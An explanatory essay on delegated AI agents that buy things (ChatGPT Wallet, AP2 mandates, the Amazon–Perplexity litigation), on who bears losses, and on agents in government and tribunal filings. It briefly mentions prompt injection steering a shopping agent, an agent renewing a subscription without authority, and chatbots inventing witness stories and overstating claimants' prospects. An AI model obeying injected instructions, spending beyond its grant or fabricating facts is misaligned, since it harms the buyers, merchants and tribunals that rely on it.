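OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for its Dots agents on 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI, a purchase works like this:

1. The user saves a card once, then asks the dot to buy a sweater or book a hotel.
2. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card.
3. The user authorises the purchase with a biometric check, such as a face scan or a fingerprint.
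4. Wallet supplies a substitute payment credential for the checkout, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details.

The review lets the user catch a wrong item, and the biometric check ties the approval to a particular person. With the substitute credential, a hidden instruction on a web page can't make the agent reveal the card number. But approval doesn't guarantee that the merchant accepted the order, so OpenAI tells users to look for the merchant's confirmation.

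This arrangement works better for a shopper with a phone in hand than for a scheduled run. If a dot finds concert tickets at 03:00, they may sell out before the user wakes up.

### A buyer who signs limits in advance

AP2 also covers buyers who are absent. One of its examples is a request to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The buyer authorises this through mandates, which are signed grants that a shop or payment company can check for itself. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate fixes one purchase within them. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the steps:

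1. The agent drafts the limits it thinks the buyer wants.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model, shows the buyer these limits. The buyer approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs two open mandates, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. The buyer can then leave.
4. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant sends it a signed cart listing the items, price and terms.
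5. The agent uses its own key to sign closed versions of both mandates for that cart.
6. The credential provider, which supplies the buyer's payment details, checks the payment mandates and issues a credential for the purchase.
7. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and takes the payment.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a complete example of an open payment mandate, for a pair of trainers:

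| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| vct | mandate.payment.open.1 | The type of mandate and its version |
| Amount range | USD, 0 to 20000 | At most $200, counted in cents |
| Allowed payees | Demo Merchant | The agent may pay only this shop |
| Reference | A hash of the open checkout mandate | The money is only for the goods listed there |
| cnf | The agent's public key | Only an agent with the matching private key can use the mandate |
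| iat and exp | 28 April 2026, 02:12:37 and 03:12:37 UTC | The mandate is valid for one hour |

The matching open checkout mandate allows one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9. Thirteen seconds after the payment limits take effect, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199. This mandate identifies the shop and the card, and contains a hash of the merchant's signed cart, which ties the payment to that cart.

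The merchant confirms that the closed checkout mandate refers to the cart it signed, that the signatures are valid, and that the cart meets every limit on the goods. The credential provider makes the same checks on the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software to carry out these checks, even if a company's agent handles the rest of the exchange. A price of $210, a second pair of trainers or an order at 03:30 would fail these checks. A merchant that can't tell whether a limit is met may return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase personally.

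### Errors that a valid mandate lets through

Suppose the city signs a mandate for the document-signing subscription that its agent once tried to renew without authority. The mandate names the supplier, caps the price at €600 and allows one payment in January. AP2 has fields for all three limits. In December the legal department moves everyone to a rival service without telling the accounts office. In January the agent renews the old subscription, which nobody wants any more, and every check passes because the payment is within the limits.

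The limits may also be wrong. The agent writes them for the buyer to approve, and AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the buyer wants. Someone who asked for trainers in European sizes could approve "size 9" without noticing, and their signature would then be proof that they consented to the wrong size.

In the example, the open mandate is signed with a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. AP2 allows this, and also allows signatures with the buyer's own key. When the provider's key is used, the shop has the provider's assurance that the buyer consented. That signature is not an independent record in a dispute between the buyer and the provider, which may also operate the agent.

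An agent could also present the same mandate to two shops. AP2 forbids the agent to retry until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, but compliance depends on the agent, since neither shop can see the other's cart. A credential provider that handles both payments could catch the duplicate by keeping a shared record, as the city does for its road maintenance budget.

AP2 also fits a single purchase better than recurring work. Its payment mandates can allow, for example, one payment a month up to 12 times, with a total budget. But according to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the limits on goods can't yet be spread over several orders, because the designers haven't worked out how to prevent duplicates. The documentation is also inconsistent. It defines the amount limit in cents and writes $200 as 20000, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied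 that second example could set a limit a hundred times too low.

### What people can use in late 2026

Most products on the market keep the buyer present during the purchase. OpenAI is rolling out Wallet to US adults who subscribe to its Pro plan. Its predecessor, Instant Checkout, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, launched in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI ended it in March 2026. Few merchants had joined, partly because OpenAI took 4% of each sale, according to Quartz (2026).

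In June, Visa and OpenAI announced that agents would be able to pay with Visa cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa supplies card tokens tied to a specific agent, and that users set spending caps and restrict which merchants it can use. In principle, the agents could shop at more than 175 million merchant locations. But during the test phase, customers can use only merchants that OpenAI has approved and must approve each transaction, according to Global News. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that purchases without a manual checkout would come "eventually". Mastercard is building similar tools for agents that buy services for businesses.

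Some users can already give an agent money to spend. MoonPay's PayBox, which Fortune (2026) covered in July, is a wallet that the user fills from a bank account or with cryptocurrency and connects to Claude or ChatGPT. The agent can then buy from participating merchants. The user can't lose more than the wallet holds, but this limit doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing.

AP2's absent-buyer mode is at an earlier stage. According to AP2's roadmap, the first version concentrated on card payments with the buyer present. Version 0.2 covers both modes and includes sample programs, which show that the method works but are not evidence that shops accept it. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for sign-in standards, where two working groups are continuing work on it.

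### Contracts that no person read

Laws on automated contracts predate language models. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracting has a similar rule for international trade.

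These rules settle whether a contract can exist, but not the harder question of whose act it was. The official commentary on the Uniform Act treats a program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. If the city's agent renewed the subscription through the city's own account, the city couldn't escape the contract merely because nobody had read the terms. It would have to argue that the agent's act wasn't the city's, which is difficult when the city supplied the agent, the account and the card. A limit in the agent's instructions would probably not help the city if the seller never saw it.

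The Uniform Act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. Someone who mistypes a quantity, for example, may be able to cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. This rule protects a human dealing with a machine, so it doesn't help the owner of an agent that orders too much.

The UN's trade law commission went further in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Under one provision, when a system takes an action that its user couldn't reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the city's agent ordered 6,000 tonnes of road salt instead of 60, a supplier that had served the city for years would have good reason to call before filling the order. The model law takes effect only in countries that enact it.

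Courts and tribunals have generally held companies responsible for what their systems did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information, and not on a contract made by the chatbot.

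In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is much less clear whose knowledge counts when a language model chooses its offer at the time of the transaction.

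### When the customer disputes the payment

US rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, but they are poorly suited to AI agents. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. For credit cards, the law caps a customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised.

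A customer who connects a card to a shopping agent has probably authorised its purchases, including bad ones. If a court treats the agent as a tool and not a person, the payment looks even more like the customer's own. The case for a refund is stronger when a fraudster has steered the agent through prompt injection, since the customer never meant to give the fraudster any authority, but the bank sees the same valid credential whether or not the agent was manipulated.

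In the EU, a payment counts as authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, and the bank must normally refund unauthorised payments. Banks and business customers can agree to drop several of the protections that consumers get. In the US, Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. An organisation that lets an agent spend money should therefore specify in its contract with the bank which payments count as authorised and when the bank must refund them.

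Visa plans to apply its usual tests to disputes, asking whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly, according to Visa's Forestell (Fortune, 2026). He said the rules might change for cases where both had done their part. The January renewal is one of those cases, since the merchant did nothing wrong and the city signed the mandate.

### Whether a site may refuse an agent

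A shop can refuse an agent even if the agent has money and a valid mandate. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public part of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon argued that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent.

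In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set a precedent that favoured Amazon. It held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a platform may withdraw an outside company's access even when users have shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned the order on 4 August.

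The August ruling depends on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

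This reasoning may not protect a delegated agent that runs on a schedule from a provider's cloud machine, because that machine contacts the shop directly, without using the user's computer. The judges left room for a different result if an AI company's own servers communicate with the site or if its agent has more autonomy, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling was also preliminary and covered only the anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still sue for breach of its terms of service or for other wrongs.

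MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from its own servers. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that on 1 December a judge cut parts of the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet decided the whole case.

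Amazon can also block agents. On 20 September it began refusing Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

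Perplexity argues that people may choose whichever AI they like. It also suspects Amazon of a commercial motive, because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages gives that suspicion some support. On appeal, the News/Media Alliance (2026) backed Amazon, while EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, backed Perplexity.

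Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, argues that sites need the power to keep out hostile traffic but tend to claim more of it than they need. If every site could enforce its own ban through its terms, people could unknowingly break a contract during ordinary errands. The case for making agents identify themselves is stronger than the case for letting sites refuse them all. Identification lets a shop detect fraud and limit automated traffic without deciding what software its customers may use. But it also makes blocking easier, so an agent that identifies itself may lose access that a disguised one keeps.

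A city has less at stake in this dispute than a shopper because it can choose suppliers that accept its agent and put that permission in the contract. It shouldn't let an agent buy from a site that forbids agents, since under the appeals court's footnote the site can still enforce its terms against users.

### Who should bear the loss

AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as parties that might bear the loss from a bad purchase, but doesn't specify which of them should. AP2's mandates are meant to provide evidence that payment networks can use to develop rules.

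The argument for making the user pay is that the user chose the agent, set its limits and benefits when it finds a bargain. If users could disown purchases freely, they could keep the good ones and return the bad ones at somebody else's expense. Merchants would then charge more or refuse agents. The argument is strongest for an organisation that tests its agent, writes the agent's grant of authority and can insure itself. It is weaker for a consumer who can't inspect the model and may not understand what the limits allow.

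There is a strong case for making a business pay for the mistakes of an agent it deploys to deal with customers. The business chose to replace a clerk with software, and customers can't know which of the agent's answers are wrong. Air Canada would have been responsible if a clerk had given the same wrong advice as its chatbot.

Developers can often prevent errors most cheaply, because one correction to the model or the harness can protect every user. They can also spread the cost. If one purchase in 200 goes wrong and the average loss is $40, a charge of 20 cents per purchase would cover the losses. Without it, a user whose purchase went wrong would lose $40 on average. But a developer doesn't know that the legal department has changed its software, and can't prevent mistakes caused by vague requests. Full liability might also lead developers to require confirmation for every purchase, which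 would rule out most unattended buying.

It seems fairer to divide losses by the kind of error than to put them all on one party. If a payment exceeds the signed limits, the company that should have rejected it can cover the loss. If the payment stays within the limits but contradicts what the buyer asked for, the agent's provider is the better candidate to cover it. If the agent bought exactly what the buyer asked for and the buyer regrets it, the buyer should bear the loss.

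AP2's mandates are enough to settle the first of these cases but not to tell the other two apart, because they record the limits and the cart, not the original request. A city that lets an agent buy things should therefore keep the request and the approval screen with the signed mandate. Without them, if the mandate allowed 6,000 tonnes of salt, the city couldn't show that it had asked for 60.

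## Delegated agents in public administration

A city can grant a permit, stop a benefit or issue a fine only under a power that a law gives to particular officials. When it buys road salt, by contrast, the law treats it much like any other customer. Governments have so far mostly kept agents away from decisions that require such a power, and much of what they call agentic AI is a pilot, a plan or a chatbot.

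### What governments have put to work

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, uses agents daily. One of them, IT Support Genie, checks the video equipment in its 59 hearing rooms several times a day, according to iTnews' *How the Fair Work Commission safely deployed Agentic AI in weeks*. Staff used to do this once a day by logging in to four portals. The same agent gives staff access to the network from abroad in five minutes instead of 30. A newer agent compiles a report on a case, often from more than 30 files, in two minutes, saving at least an hour.

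The article is part of a series for technology vendors and cites no independent measurement. Its figure of 50 hearings a day in each of 59 rooms is hard to believe, because the tribunal would then hold about 740,000 hearings a year, or 17 for every application it received in 2024–25. The article also describes staff running the equipment checks, so a person rather than a schedule may still start them.

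In May 2026, the Fair Work Commission was still developing software to help staff check workplace agreements, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). Its AI voice agent for the telephone helpline was only a proof of concept, and the tribunal hadn't decided whether to pay for further work. APS AI Tracker, which follows Australian agencies' published statements about AI, reports in *Fair Work Commission* that by October the tribunal had disclosed using agents for administrative tasks and AI for the first sorting of agreements. None of these systems decides cases.

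Virginia is an example of how claims about agents become exaggerated. PYMNTS credited agentic AI with cutting the state's permit processing times by nearly 80% and finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) instead credits much of the faster processing to a public website where applicants can follow each permit and managers can see which office is slow. A cut of 80% or more was the best result at any agency, not the average. Five agencies on the website cut their times by at least 20%. The agencies reported these figures themselves, without a comparison group. They began using AI only at the end of the governor's term, when at least two started pilots that checked applications for missing items.

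Virginia used agentic AI to review its regulations, under an order that Governor Glenn Youngkin issued in July 2025. A contractor, Vulcan Technologies, analysed every regulation and guidance document and suggested cuts. Most of the state's deregulation came before this review. In July a spokesman for the governor said that AI "has not played a role", apparently meaning in the cuts up to then (WTOP, *Gov. Youngkin turns to AI to cut more red tape*, 2025). By January 2026 Virginia had halved the length of its guidance documents, almost entirely by deleting whole documents that were out of date. The AI had suggested trimming most documents by 10% to 50%, and agencies had only begun to make those cuts.

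Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, then cancelled the order and the pilot's guidance, effective 1 July 2026. Virginia still reviews each regulation every four years, which is not often enough to need a scheduled agent.

US federal agencies are mostly at an earlier stage. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the Social Security Administration, said in June that agentic AI was ready for his agency's work. But according to MeriTalk, the tool he described in daily use is a chatbot that answers staff questions about policy and links to the text. The State Department was "at an exploration stage" in April, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). It may use agents to organise diplomats' moves between postings, which involve dozens of computer systems, but it won't let them decide foreign policy. The Transportation Department is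 still only considering agents to request documents from lorry and bus companies. Officials at the FBI and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement were more hesitant, according to FedScoop.

### Whose decision it is

A public power belongs to a particular office. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026) is typical in how precisely it assigns such powers. For most proposed regulations, the attorney general's office assesses whether the agency has legal authority, the budget department prepares an analysis within 45 days, and a cabinet secretary makes a recommendation within 14 days. The governor's chief of staff may then approve the regulation on her behalf. If someone else approved it, a lawyer could question whether the approval was valid.

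In common-law countries, someone who holds a statutory power generally can't delegate it unless the statute allows it. But in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that officials may act in their minister's name, because no minister could personally take every decision and the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do. That reasoning could extend to software, since the minister would answer for it too.

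In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a letter, generated from a template, that appeared to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then claimed the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest. The third disagreed, partly because so much of government already works through automated letters. Under the majority's reasoning, a letter sent by a scheduled agent might not bind the office, even if a citizen has relied on it.

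Legislatures can authorise machines to make administrative decisions. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which then count as the minister's own. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement, which mostly limits full automation to work that a script could do.

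In June the Australian government introduced a bill that would let the president of the Fair Work Commission delegate to senior staff the job of certifying that a dispute remains unresolved, according to Mondaq's *New Legislation To Address AI And The Fair Work Commission's Caseload Challenge* (2026). At present a member of the tribunal must do it. If giving the job to a senior employee takes an act of parliament, giving it to an agent presumably would too. The Fair Work Commission's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* rules out decisions by generative AI on the ground that only "an appropriate human office holder" can exercise the power.

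Giving an AI agent an official title doesn't give it legal power. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously an AI assistant on the government's website, as a minister responsible for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked, so a person remained accountable.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

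Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. A public body will normally need authorisation in law, since applicants for a permit or a benefit can't freely refuse the body's terms.

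The word "solely" leaves room for a workaround in which an agent decides and an official signs. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. A German company calculated credit scores, and lenders made the final loan decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to refuse could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the restrictions for most kinds of data, but the rules still depend on whether a person had "meaningful" involvement.

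These laws predate widespread use of agents or don't mention them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore published in January 2026, is guidance specifically for agents. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do and keep people accountable for it. The framework is voluntary and doesn't specify who may lawfully exercise a statutory power.

### One application for a permit

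Suppose a café applies to the city to put six tables on the pavement from April to October. An agent runs every night on the new applications. The exact rules vary between countries, but the work could divide like this:

| Step | What the agent may do | What needs an official |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness | Look for the form, the plan, the insurance certificate and the fee | Doubtful cases |
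| Request documents | Send a standard letter listing what is missing | Closing the application if nothing arrives |
| Check facts | Look up the business and compare the plan with the city's map of the pavement | Conflicting evidence and site visits |
| Handle objections | Group neighbours' objections by subject, with links to the originals | Reading them and deciding how much weight they deserve |
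| Decide | Nothing | Granting, attaching conditions or refusing |
| Write the letter | Draft it from the official's notes | Checking the reasons and signing |
| Hear an appeal | Assemble the file | A new decision, by someone who didn't make the first one |

Virginia's pilots cover the first row, and the Transportation Department's idea covers the second. The second row is riskier than it looks, because in many places a request for missing documents pauses the time limit for a decision. If the agent wrongly asks for documents in 2% of 3,000 applications a year, 60 applicants wait longer for no reason. If it also closes files automatically when nobody replies, that amounts to refusing permits without an official.

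The café owner is entitled to know why the city refused. A language model can write a persuasive letter for almost any outcome, so if the official signs a refusal that the agent has already drafted, the letter may contain reasons that nobody had. It would be better for the official to record her decision and main reason in a sentence or two before the agent drafts the letter. The record would also give the city evidence of the official's involvement if the owner relies on Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that someone affected by an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A plausible story written afterwards wouldn't satisfy that requirement.

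The audit record for an administrative decision needs to contain more than the record for an invoice. Besides the agent's actions, it should include the legal provision, the official's name, the evidence she had and her reasons. The time she spent on each file is also useful. If an official got through 3,000 files in 50 hours, she spent an average of one minute on each, and a court might doubt that she was meaningfully involved.

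### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard warning about automation in government, although it involved no AI agent. From 2015 to 2019 the welfare authorities used a computer program to recover benefits they believed they had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The program divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

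Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would compare this average with the zero she had correctly reported while on benefits, and treat the A$1,000 as undeclared income. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

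In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Most of the A$1.8 billion settlement mentioned in Workato's *How the Fair Work Commission Deployed Agentic AI in Weeks, Not Years* was money the government returned or stopped claiming. Compensation was A$112 million, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, and that the cabinet proposal did not reveal this.

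The kinds of permissions and records used for delegated agents would have caught some of this. A policy check could have blocked any debt without evidence of earnings for each fortnight it covered. If the audit record had included a field for the evidence behind each debt, one search would have shown how many debts were based only on an average. Checking a random sample of 300 debts against payslips would probably have revealed the problem within weeks.

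None of this would have fixed the main fault, which was that the rule itself was unlawful. The program did what its principal wanted. A policy check built by the department would presumably have enforced averaging, and the audit records would have shown 433,000 people treated in accordance with policy. Some officials already knew about the legal advice, so they would have learned little from better logs. Tribunal members also rejected individual debts, but the department didn't appeal, and the scheme continued.

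A bad rule needs different safeguards. The grant can name the law that permits the action and the lawyer who confirmed it, and the broker can withhold credentials if that entry is empty. Someone could still make a false entry, but only under their own name. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended telling people when a government uses automated decisions, giving them a clear way to seek review, and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. An outside accountant could have quickly found the fault in Robodebt's arithmetic.

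### Agents on the citizen's side

Citizens can also use AI in their dealings with government. Most measurements so far cover people who draft documents with a chatbot and file them personally. Delegated agents could make filing even easier, since products such as Dots can already use websites and send email for their owners.

The Fair Work Commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, Dynamic Business reported. In the ten months to April 2026 it received 44,039, a rate of about 53,000 a year. Claims that an employer had punished someone, short of dismissal, for using a workplace right rose 135%, according to Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims*. Unfair dismissal claims rose 41% against a three-year average.

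Adam Hatcher, the tribunal's president, attributes the growth mainly to AI. He argues in *President's statement* (2026) that dismissal claims followed the state of the labour market until about the time chatbots became popular, and that AI-generated language is now widespread in applications. According to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent*, Hatcher has also pointed out that the growth is in the traditional kinds of cases, which weakens the other explanation, that recent laws gave the tribunal new kinds.

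The tribunal's own survey is a reason for some caution about attributing the growth in applications to AI. About 40% of the applicants surveyed had used generative AI, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). If that held for all 53,000 applications, about 21,000 would have involved AI, compared with growth of about 22,000 since 2023. AI could then explain all of the growth only if practically everyone who used it would not otherwise have applied, and most of the growth only if about half would not have. That is possible, and the survey figure may be too low, since tribunal members noticed AI in 50% to 75% of their cases. But AI drafting is also likely to be common among people who would have applied anyway.

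The research suggests how AI could bring in new claims. Chatbots make applying easier, so fewer people give up. They also overstate applicants' chances and steer people who don't qualify to claim unfair dismissal towards a different type of claim. Hatcher tested ChatGPT with an invented dismissal. In under ten minutes, it wrote an application and a witness statement with a largely made-up story. It also suggested that he might get A$15,000 to A$40,000, although the case had no reasonable prospect of success on the facts he had given it.

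More claims take up more time for everyone involved. One employer told the researchers that contested dismissals had risen almost tenfold since early 2024. The tribunal has begun to miss its targets for deciding cases within 12 weeks, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. It also has to cut its budget by about 11% while its workload is up 75% on three years ago, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). If nothing else changed, that would leave about half as much money per unit of work.

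Offices elsewhere describe similar problems without giving numbers. The Edge Singapore reported that Australia's financial complaints authority has seen more complaints written with AI, some of them inaccurate or based on arguments that don't apply in Australian law. It also reported concerns about extra work at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal.

### What offices can do about the volume

Since 20 October, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose it and check that the contents are correct and relevant. A person must do the checking, not another AI tool. Witnesses must confirm that a statement reflects their own knowledge and words. Lawyers and paid representatives must also link to every case they cite. If people ignore the rules, the Commission can disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case.

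The rules should reduce invented cases but will probably do less to reduce the number of claims. They apply once somebody has started preparing a claim, and the research found that AI matters most earlier, when people decide whether to claim. Other measures act closer to that decision. Tribunal staff are testing early phone calls to both sides, usually within 14 days, and report that many cases end quickly as a result. The government's bill would let the tribunal require people with a record of hopeless claims to get permission before filing more. The researchers suggested stricter eligibility checks and perhaps an AI tool, run by the tribunal, that could tell people early on that they don't qualify.

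There is a good case for leaving citizens free to use AI. A dismissed worker has 21 days to apply, often can't afford a lawyer, and may never have heard of the tribunal. Hatcher himself calls it a "win in terms of access to justice" that a chatbot can explain this in a few minutes. An office that uses agents to check applications has weak grounds to object when applicants use them. Some of the extra claims will be valid ones that people would once have abandoned.

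The case against AI-assisted filing is that it makes claims almost effortless to file but not to read. A hopeless claim burdens the employer who must answer it and delays workers with strong cases. It may also harm the applicant, if a chatbot has persuaded them to spend months on it. A filing fee would discourage some of these claims, but it would also deter poor people with good ones. Holding a person responsible for each document seems fairer, and the tribunal disregards AI use when it judges a document's merits.

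Delegated agents would strain this compromise. Suppose one resident sets up an agent that objects to every permit application the city publishes. If there are 3,000 applications a year and each objection takes ten minutes to read, the agent would take up 500 hours of an official's time each year. The city could require a named person to confirm each objection, as the payments officer does with drafts. That person would have to confirm 3,000 objections a year, and most people would give up or confirm only the ones they care about.

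Public consultations are especially exposed to mass-generated comments. Virginia requires its agencies to set up procedures for answering every public comment on a proposed regulation in writing, so each generated comment could create a duty to reply. The problem predates language models. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An agency can defend itself by looking for new arguments instead of counting comments. It can use an agent to group comments that make the same point, have an official read at least a sample from every group, and answer each point once in public. A new argument then counts the same however many people or agents send it, so there is little to gain from sending it repeatedly.
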